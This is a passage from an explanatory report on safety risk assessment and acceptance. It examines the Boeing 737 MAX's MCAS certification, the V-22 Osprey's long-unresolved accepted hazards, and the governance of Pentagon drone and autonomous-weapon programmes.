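| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it | Activates wrongly and the pilot takes over ten seconds to react |

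A hazardous malfunction may occur no more than once in 10 million hours. To meet that limit for MCAS, Boeing factored in the probability that an airliner is outside its normal range of flight, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, since 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 is 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard approach. In its view, the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which conditions to test in flight, not for calculating safety. In any case, both accidents began in an ordinary climb after take-off, where Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less severe.

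The ratings also depended on the pilot responding quickly. FAA guidance commonly allows one second to recognise a fault and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. If the pilot took ten seconds, MCAS could complete its full movement of 2.5 degrees.

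Boeing had evidence that this could happen. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". From 2015 to 2018, Boeing repeated the finding in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements. The same document recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, which gave Boeing some basis for its assumption. But the finding showed that a qualified pilot could react slowly enough to make the malfunction catastrophic, the worst category. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing gave the result to the FAA, airlines or their pilots, and noted that no rule required it to do so.

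The four-second figure was also an old assumption applied to a new use. The FAA wrote the guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond, but manufacturers used it to predict what airline pilots would do on a routine flight. The three-second reaction time dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance and several that showed much slower reactions.

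A test of how the aircraft handled with its stabilizer out of position had a similar weakness. Boeing used a displacement of 0.6 degrees, which is how far the stabilizer moves in three seconds at the normal electric rate of 0.2 degrees per second. At MCAS's faster rate, it would have moved 0.81 degrees in the same time.

### Why one sensor was enough

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS read only one of them at a time. If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the ban on designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe would have ruled this out. With a lower rating, Boeing could rely on one sensor as long as the sensor's calculated failure rate was low enough and pilots reacted as expected.

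Classifying MCAS differently might also have exposed the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS and related functions might be a stall identification system, which warns or acts when an aircraft is about to stall. Under FAA guidance, such a system is unacceptable if a single failure can trigger it. Boeing instead treated MCAS as part of the 737's existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabilizer automatically.

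The rules for modified aircraft made the sensors easy to overlook. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. Boeing had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not affect how they worked. But their readings could now cause MCAS to move the tail, which made a false reading much more dangerous than before. The review team therefore recommended that regulators also examine areas "affecting a change".

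In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what was wrong and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention that the crew had used the stabilizer cutout switches.

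The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

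In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS itself: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount it moved the stabilizer. Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots. There were real failures in maintenance, and Indonesian investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair because the photographs showed a different aircraft. The crew on the flight from Denpasar also managed to stop MCAS, but they had an extra pilot to help, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had made a third person in the cockpit a condition of the safety assessment. Pilots also didn't know MCAS existed.

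The MAX's approved design included an alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which might have helped, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing noticed the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, when it expected to introduce the MAX 10. It told neither its customers nor the FAA. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 aircraft had left the factory without a working alert. The FAA's acting head later explained that safety regulations did not require the alert, but every aircraft had to have it once it was part of the approved design. Only the regulator could relax that requirement, so by delaying the fix Boeing had in effect exempted itself for three years.

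### No simulator training

Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus's A320neo. MAX programme managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from a set of avionics tests to save money. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that cost and schedule pressure had undermined safety, although it did not trace the decision to rely on a single sensor to a particular deadline.

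Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after "Level B" training, which can consist of lectures or a computer course followed by a test. Airlines would avoid the cost of simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discounts could have reached $391 million.

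In May 2013 Teal listed MCAS among the risks to Level B training. A few weeks later, Boeing employees discussed how to describe the system. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

Boeing has a reasonable reply to part of this criticism. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had expressly called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, some of which called it new, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. Commonality also had a sensible aim, because pilots who switch between similar aircraft benefit when both behave alike. But the reasons recorded in the minutes for the description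 were cost and training, which have no bearing on how dangerous the function was.

The training goal also discouraged Boeing from adding other safety features. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-generated airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on the 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

### Who at the FAA knew

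Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but the agency's technical specialists could not have learned from the documents which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. It believed that specialists with all the information would probably have demanded a separate analysis and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls.

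On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, so the board that set training requirements never properly assessed MCAS. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

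The FAA delegates checks to manufacturers' employees, which complicates the question of who knew. At Boeing, these authorised representatives are supposed to act for the regulator. At least four of them knew about the ten-second simulator result, and none reported it to the FAA. The engineer who asked about single-sensor failures in 2015 was also a representative, as was the person who approved the plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

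Delegation is common around the world, and the review team did not consider it unsafe in itself. It gives regulators access to expertise they could not easily hire. But the regulator needs enough experienced staff to question what the delegates approve, and the team found that the FAA's Boeing office may have had too few.

The FAA's handling of the rudder cables shows that full knowledge was not always enough. In 1997, when it reviewed an earlier 737, the agency accepted a design in which fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cables that move the rudder. Its written record of accepting this risk was good because it listed new engines and more thrust as changes that would each require another review.

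The MAX had new engines, and FAA specialists reviewed the design again. At least six of them refused to agree to a proposal that would let Boeing comply without changing the design. In January 2017 an expert panel found that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board agreed. The responsible manager nevertheless decided that the certification had followed all the rules and procedures. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted 18 FAA officials who disagreed with the manager and found no persuasive rebuttal of their concerns. The manager was entitled to decide, but the stated reason covered only the procedure and did not address the hazard.

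### The 2020 law and its deadline

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that they had followed the Changed Product Rule. Congress responded by changing the requirements in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it works and how it can fail. They must also report later changes that would materially alter what they disclosed. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems include a roughly similar duty. The Act also requires the FAA to check at several stages whether a system has changed enough to count as novel.

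The 2020 law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a central cockpit alerting system. Most modern airliners have such a system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA had excused the MAX from having one after Boeing argued that a new system would be impractical and expensive.

Boeing was still seeking approval for the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. It argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an exemption. In late December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law took effect.

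As a condition, Congress required the whole MAX family to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which adds a calculated value to the readings from the two sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and aircraft already in service must have them within three years of that certification. Congress thus dropped the requirement for a modern alerting system on these models in return for protection against the kind of false reading that had started both accidents.

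At the end of 2025, the FAA had not certified the MAX 7 or the MAX 10, partly because Boeing was still fixing an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. Both retrofit deadlines are counted from the MAX 10's approval, so neither period had begun.

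## The V-22 Osprey: accepted risks that stayed open for years

The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Bell and Boeing developed it, and the US Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy fly it. Four crashes between March 2022 and November 2023 killed 20 service members. The officials responsible for the Osprey had known about the faults behind two of these crashes for more than a decade, and they had a formal procedure for grading and accepting such risks. This differs from the case of the 737 MAX, where the safety assessment had described a milder version of the system that failed.

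### How the Pentagon grades a risk

The procedure comes from MIL-STD-882E, a Defense Department standard from 2012. It remains in force in an amended edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the standard's definitions, lists four categories of severity:

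- Catastrophic (1): death, permanent total disability or a loss above $10 million.
- Critical (2): permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal (3): an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible (4): anything less.

The first three categories also cover environmental damage. A severity and a probability together make a code such as 1D, which the Osprey programme writes as I-D. The table converts each code into a risk level.

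| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
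| Improbable (E): so unlikely that engineers can assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, Eliminated (F), is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether.

A risk's level determines who may accept it. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), an Air Force briefing, quotes the Department of Defense's instruction. A programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the head of purchasing for a whole service. In the Navy, that executive is an assistant secretary, according to the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007). The department has since moved this part of the instruction into a new one, *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020).

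Serious and High risks also need the agreement of a user representative, a command that represents the people who will fly and maintain the aircraft. The representative must be equivalent in rank to the person accepting the risk. Forbes explains that users need this veto because they, not the officials who buy the aircraft, will be exposed to the danger.

These levels determine how senior an official must be to accept a risk, and a sufficiently senior official can accept even a High one. Civil aviation instead sets limits that a design should meet before approval, such as the usual one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. The military standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further protection. This lets commanders take risks that a military mission may justify, but it also means that the label "acceptable" records an official's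 decision and is not an independent measure of safety.

### One hazard, two estimates

Suppose a gearbox failure would destroy an aircraft and kill its crew. Engineers first estimate the chance of this at 2 in 1,000 over the life of each aircraft. They rate the hazard catastrophic in severity and occasional in probability, or 1C. That makes it a High risk, which the component acquisition executive must sign off on.

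They then inspect more gearboxes and lower the estimate to 1 in 2,000. The hazard is still catastrophic but now remote, or 1D. Its level falls from High to Serious, so the programme executive officer can accept the risk instead. In a fleet of 400 aircraft, the expected number of losses falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If another study puts the chance below one in a million, the code becomes 1E and the level Medium. The programme manager can then accept the risk without the users' formal agreement.

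If the new estimates are sound, the system is working as it should, because senior officials have limited time and should spend it on the greatest risks. But a lower estimate also reclassifies the risk, and the programme office that prepares the estimate may welcome an approval that is easier to get. The evidence for the lower probability therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the protections themselves.

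The probability levels are also very broad. In the numerical guide to the standard, "remote" runs from one in 1,000 down to one in a million. For the fleet of 400, expected losses could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.0004 with the same code and the same signatory, so a risk can grow a hundredfold without moving to a higher level. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the committee that chose these numbers had too few levels to make each one ten times rarer than the last. It therefore jumped from a thousandth to a millionth, a figure that came from munitions work and had seemed out of reach.

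### Why the standard dropped "residual risk"

The Department of Defense's previous edition of *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) had managers accept the "residual risk" once a project had carried out or exhausted all its protections. In March 2007 the department began to require acceptance before a project exposed anyone to a known hazard. The term "residual risk" did not fit this policy, because test pilots fly an aircraft long before its protections are complete. Rodriguez adds that accepting a risk only once had encouraged teams to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce them.

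MIL-STD-882E uses three terms instead. Initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard's risk, kept as a fixed baseline. Event risk is the risk of a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test flight or the delivery of aircraft to squadrons. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach.

For example, a gearbox might have an initial risk of 1C and a target risk of 1E that depends on a new gear five years away. If squadrons receive the aircraft with the old gear, the event risk is still 1C, which is High. The component acquisition executive must accept that risk, and the manager cannot use the planned gear to justify a lower-ranking signature.

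Each risk acceptance covers only a given configuration, use and environment, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, Gill's 2012 briefing on the acceptance rules. If the risk level later rises, the programme needs a new acceptance before it exposes people to the greater risk. An acceptance can stand for years, whereas Shuttle managers waived their launch constraint flight by flight. The government must keep the acceptance's supporting documents for the life of the system, according to the standard's text in AcqNotes' *Element 7 “Accept risk and document”*.

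The rule is hard to apply when engineers discover a hazard in aircraft that are already flying. Read literally, it requires an immediate signature or a grounded fleet, which Forbes called an "impossible situation". In September 2015 the Air Force adopted a compromise for High risks. The programme manager must notify the acquisition executive and the users' commander within 24 hours. Unless one of them objects, the notice creates an interim acceptance, typically for several days. Before it expires, the manager must request a longer acceptance, also for a fixed period, and set out a plan and budget for reducing the risk. If the risk cannot be reduced further, the acceptance can last for the rest of the aircraft's life.

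The programme manager and the acquisition executive can only recommend grounding a fleet, and each operational commander decides for the aircraft under their command. Gill advised that anyone who accepts a new risk to avoid a grounding should set a deadline for funding and installing the fix.

### Accident rates

Two reviews of the Osprey came out on 12 December 2025, one by Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, and one by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 18 serious non-combat accidents in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, which it defined as accidents that caused death, permanent disability, extensive hospitalisation, at least $600,000 of damage or the loss of an aircraft.

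*Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), reports that the Marine Corps averaged 8.58 serious Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours from 2015 to 2022 and 13.93 in the following two years, an increase of 62 per cent. Over the same periods, the Air Force's rate rose 75 per cent, from 50.58 to 88.74. The Navy, which began operating its Ospreys in 2021, had no serious accidents with them through 2024.

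The Air Force has only 52 Ospreys, so a few accidents can shift its rate considerably. A threshold based on repair costs also makes an aircraft with expensive parts look worse than one with cheap parts. But the Osprey's record was also poor over a longer period, with the highest serious accident rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years GAO compared.

GAO counted 242 causes reported by investigators, of which 138 were human errors, including failures of training and supervision, and 73 were failures of parts or systems. An accident can have several causes, and defence officials told GAO that mechanical failure and human error often occurred together.

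The Navy's review found that seven of 12 accidents in Class A, the most severe category, involved failed parts, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). The programme office had already entered those risks in its database, and they led to catastrophic outcomes in five of the 12 accidents.

### Two different lists of 28 risks

Both reviews also gave the figure 28, so they are easy to confuse. Press reports described the Navy's 28 as unresolved catastrophic risks and GAO's 28 as unresolved "serious and medium" risks. The Navy sorted by severity alone, while GAO used risk levels, which combine severity with probability.

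GAO began with 79 risk assessments that the programme office had identified since 2010. By June 2025 the office had closed 45, which GAO says means it had put protections in place and accepted the residual risk. The programme was still using the word "closed" years after the standard's drafters tried to get rid of it. Nineteen of the other 34 were open, with no analysis or response yet, and 15 were in "monitor" status, meaning that the office was watching for trends. Six of those 15 covered general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the programme had accepted for its whole life. GAO excluded these six, leaving 28.

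The Navy's figure of 28 combines 12 risks coded I-D and 16 coded I-E, according to The Air Current (2025), an aviation news service. Any one of them could destroy an aircraft or kill people.

| | GAO's 28 | The Navy's 28 |
|---|---|---|
| What they have in common | Unresolved and specific to the Osprey | Unresolved and catastrophic in severity |
| Calculation | 34 − 6 | 12 + 16 |
| Risk levels | Serious and Medium | 12 Serious, 16 Medium |
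| Age | Median of about 9 years | Average of more than 10 years |

The GAO and Navy lists overlap but cannot be identical. Air Force Times (2025) reported that GAO's list contained eight Serious risks with potentially catastrophic results, while the Navy's had 12. The Navy probably included some of the general flying hazards that GAO left out. GAO's list also contains Medium risks whose worst result would be critical, which the Navy's count excludes because it is based on severity. The Navy listed a further Serious risk, coded II-C, outside its 28 for the same reason.

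"Medium" is misleading for many of these risks. A hazard coded I-E could kill everyone aboard, and it is rated Medium rather than Serious only because its estimated probability is low.

Of the 28 risks GAO counted, 17 had been unresolved for between six and 14 years, and the eight Serious ones had been unresolved for a median of ten. Among the Navy's aircraft, only the F-35 fighter had more unresolved catastrophic risks, and only two of the F-35's were I-D. Six of the Osprey's 12 I-D risks had already occurred, in 74 in-flight events over the life of the programme, and three of those events had catastrophic outcomes. This count covers only unresolved I-D risks, so it is separate from the count of five catastrophic outcomes among the 12 recent accidents.

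The acceptance procedure covers one hazard at a time, although crews are exposed to all of them together. In the Osprey programme, a risk rated I-D is likely to cause a catastrophe at least once in a million flight hours. If the 12 risks are separate and each has the lowest rate in that band, together they would cause a catastrophe about once in 83,000 hours (1,000,000 ÷ 12). NAVAIR acknowledged that it did not regularly review an aircraft's certification to account for risk that had built up since it was issued.

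### The clutch and the gears

One of the 12 risks was hard clutch engagement, in which the clutch between an engine and its rotor gearbox slips, then abruptly grips again. The surge of power can damage the drive system and make the aircraft uncontrollable. Engineers first observed this in 2010, and the programme classified it as I-D. The programme redesigned the clutch, ran tests and updated its procedures and simulators, but did not fully understand how the input quill assembly, which joins the gearbox to the engine, was failing. In June 2022, a hard clutch engagement caused a Marine Corps Osprey to crash in California, killing all five people aboard.

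The programme had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023, when it limited how long an input quill assembly could stay in service. The Air Current quotes the Navy's finding that hard clutch engagements continued until then. Officials had responded to the hazard several times without controlling it, so a record of completed actions would have made the aircraft look safer than it was.

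The other fault was in the gears' steel, an alloy called X-53, where small impurities called inclusions can start cracks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) reports 22 cases since 2006 in which inclusions cracked drive-system gears, three of which failed catastrophically. In November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan because of a gear failure, killing eight people. The services grounded the whole fleet for about three months.

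The programme office formally accepted the overall inclusion risk in March 2024, the month the grounding ended. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the office had not formally assessed the risk before then. But The Air Current had seen internal assessments showing that NAVAIR had known about inclusions for over a decade, and the Air Force's accident investigators found that the programme office had not passed on the results of earlier gearbox assessments. These accounts are consistent if the earlier work covered only parts of the problem and nobody submitted the overall risk for acceptance until 2024.

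A Serious risk needs the users' agreement, so without this delay, a formal request would have brought the gear problem to each service's attention before the crash. Moldafsky noted that the lack of communication had limited the services' opportunities to change their guidance and training. It is uncertain whether different guidance would have saved the crew off Japan, but the people flying the aircraft did not get to decide how much of this risk to take.

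In November 2024, another gear failed because of an inclusion, and that crew landed safely. Most such failures occur early in a gear's life, so the programme placed extra restrictions on aircraft with newer gears. It also chose a cleaner steel, which the manufacturer melts three times instead of twice.

An assessment from December 2024 estimated that this "triple-melt" steel would reduce inclusion failures by 85 per cent, yet leave the risk at I-D "for the foreseeable future". If catastrophic failures fall in the same proportion as the rest, and at least one per million flight hours still remains, the old gears must have been causing at least 6.7 per million hours (1 ÷ 0.15), or one in every 150,000 hours.

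The programme planned to start fitting triple-melt gears in the summer of 2025 but postponed this to January 2026. In December 2025 a spokesperson said that the work was "on schedule", which was true of the revised start date but not the original one. The programme aims to finish the retrofit in 2033, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). The redesigned input quill assembly should reach the first aircraft in 2027 and the last in 2034, 24 years after engineers first saw the clutch problem.

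### Three services and one programme office

The Joint Program Office manages the Osprey for the Marine Corps (348 aircraft in June 2025), the Air Force (52) and the Navy (29). Under the acceptance rules, each service's representative must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk in a joint programme. This requirement does not commit any of the services to paying for a permanent repair afterwards.

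Repairs also needed money and aircraft that the services controlled. Officials told GAO that funding priorities shifted and that it was hard to take enough aircraft out of use for modifications across fleets of different sizes. According to the Navy's review, the services also differed in their missions, priorities and tolerance for risk. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had recommended improvements, but none included a way to track whether anyone carried them out.

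Squadrons told GAO that their top concerns included overstretched maintenance crews and inexperienced aircrew, but the joint process did not cover these problems. The programme office considered them out of scope because each service manages its own personnel and training, so it did not analyse them or assign anyone to deal with them. *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), a rebuttal of GAO on the defence website SLDinfo, objects that the auditors separated faults in the aircraft too sharply from problems such as these. The objection is partly fair, since most reported causes were human errors. But the programme office had itself separated the two, and GAO recommended that it handle both kinds of risk together.

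The services also shared information poorly. From 2020 to 2025 they held no joint forum on Osprey knowledge and emergency procedures. A Marine officer told GAO that crews relied on "underground" sharing with other services, and an Air Force officer described relying on friends in other units. In early 2024 a check of logbooks across the three services found more than 40 safety-critical parts that had stayed in use beyond their permitted life. This is especially worrying because a limit on service life finally brought the clutch problem under some control, and such a limit doesn't work if the squadron loses track of the part's age.

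Moldafsky credits the Navy with improvements since 2024, including action plans that name a responsible person, a completion date and a source of funds. But the documents GAO reviewed covered only Navy and Marine Corps aircraft, although the Air Force had the highest accident rate. No one had decided who should regularly review progress and report it to the crews.

### The Navy's case for flying

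NAVAIR (2025) concluded that the Osprey is airworthy "under established controls", which include the life limit on the input quill assembly, stricter criteria for landing after a gearbox warning and the restrictions on newer gears. The services are also installing sensors to monitor gearbox vibration. The argument for continuing to fly the aircraft is that these measures make it safe enough while the permanent repairs proceed, and that the services need it for missions no other aircraft can do as well.

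The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) reports that since 2006 the programme has eliminated 29 catastrophic risks, downgraded five serious ones and completed 176 safety-related hardware modifications, with 56 more in progress. A count of unresolved risks leaves out this work. It may also make a programme that searches thoroughly for hazards look worse, because a thorough search produces a longer list.

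This is a fair defence of the decision to keep flying, but it does little to explain why known hazards went unaddressed for so long. The Navy's own review found that the programme had often identified risks without actively working to close them. An I-D code allows a frequency at least 1,000 times the usual civil limit for a catastrophic failure. According to The Air Current, almost no military aircraft would receive initial certification with such a risk. The Osprey's airworthiness therefore depends heavily on squadrons following the interim controls for most of another decade.

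NAVAIR made 32 recommendations by its own count, or 34 by GAO's. They include annual reviews of every open risk, yearly briefings for crews and plans to eliminate or downgrade the remaining I-D and I-E risks. GAO made five recommendations of its own, on analysing all types of risk, overseeing repairs, sharing accident information, meeting regularly and tracking parts. The Defense Department agreed with all five, but GAO still listed them all as open in July 2026.

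## Pentagon drones and military AI: programmes moved, renamed and accelerated

In August 2023 the US Department of Defense launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones and other uncrewed vehicles within two years. The work has since moved to a group under Special Operations Command, then to an office that manages most of the Pentagon's drones, and a task force is now using it to prepare a new military command. Meanwhile the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, loosened several of its rules for approving drones and AI. Auditors could count the Osprey's hazards because one programme office recorded them in a database for years. Replicator's requirements and test results are mostly secret, so it is much harder to tell which of them were kept after each move.

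### Replicator and its successors

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator as a way to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Its first part was to supply "attritable" systems, cheap enough that commanders can accept losing some. A second part, added in 2024, covered defence against small drones.

The Pentagon's public target for Replicator was thousands of systems by August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a former defence official said that only hundreds had arrived by then. The department withheld most details, citing operational security, and some members of Congress said they had trouble getting information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how accurate, reliable or resistant to jamming a Replicator drone had to be.

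Early results were poor. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes exercises in which software often failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets. Some systems were unfinished or still concepts when the department selected them. But exercises are meant to expose faults, and without the original requirements, it is impossible to tell from these failures whether anyone lowered a requirement.

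In 2025 the department gave the drones to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. DAWG had less than two years to deliver a reliable fleet. The counter-drone work went to another new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of Replicator by Hicks and Sherman, argues that the programme's intent, approach and funding have continued under new names. That may well be right, but a programme can lose its test requirements even when its purpose and funding continue.

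On 29 June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put both bodies under one portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), this manager decides when a programme may advance, directs its budget, sets its safety certification standards and oversees its operational tests. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The largest acquisition programmes stay outside the portfolio.

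The arrangement has one clear advantage over the Osprey's, where three services shared an aircraft and nobody could commit them all to a repair. But it combines jobs that NASA separated after Columbia, because the person who sets the safety standards must also deliver drones quickly, under a memo that calls speed of execution "paramount".

The memo gives the new manager 90 days from appointment to list every programme in the portfolio, with its cost, schedule, resources, personnel, industry performance and operational impact. The list need not include open hazards, existing waivers or the conditions attached to earlier approvals. The manager can still collect these, and a careful one would, because the new owner of the pump in the first section lacked them.

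On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, the team that will set it up. Two weeks later, an official said that DAWG would become part of a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists the task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, while the portfolio manager handles development testing. The task force would therefore both deploy the drones and run their final tests.

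A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's "initial operational capability". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports milestones from the memo for career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None concerns testing or safety, though a one-page memo about setting up a headquarters may not be the place for such milestones. No public performance standard accompanies the date either.

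| Step | Carried over, at least on paper | Changed | Cannot be traced publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2023 | Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons | A target of thousands of systems in two years | Performance requirements and test results |
| DAWG, 2025 | The same directive, which covers Special Operations Command by name | New owner and new deadline | Whether Replicator's requirements moved with the drones |
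| Portfolio manager, June 2026 | The directive, which the memo neither mentions nor suspends | One office controls budgets, safety standards and test oversight | Whether earlier approvals and open hazards came too |
| Task force and planned command, late 2026 | The directive | Operational testing moves to the task force | The standard for "initial operational capability" |

The Pentagon's independent test office could in principle provide continuity, because it sits outside all these programmes. Hegseth cut its civilian jobs from 126 to 30 in 2025. It now oversees 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). Those programmes are not all drones, and the other 95 or so must still do their own testing, but no outsider checks it.

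### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive, replaced a 2012 version and applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Hicks signed the directive seven months before launching Replicator.

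The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, rather than approve each shot. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". Given what the directive allows, this revision did not necessarily breach it. The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which goes further than the directive requires.

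The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. The system safety standard behind the Osprey's risk codes also applies. But the directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and assigns an under secretary to oversee research priorities, including setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

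Many autonomous weapons need a senior review as well as testing. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Before fielding, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and a legal review, and that somebody will monitor changes in how people use it.

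Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and systems, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Officials are supposed to document why they treat a weapon as exempt.

Unlike the rules Boeing worked under, the directive directly addresses re-scoping. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. If the three officials approved a drone to hunt radar stations in open desert, using it against trucks in a town would change both its targets and its surroundings. A semi-autonomous drone would need its first review if a software update let it choose its own targets, unless one of the defensive exemptions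 applied. This could matter for Replicator's successors, since the programme's second round of purchases emphasised software that lets drones work together.

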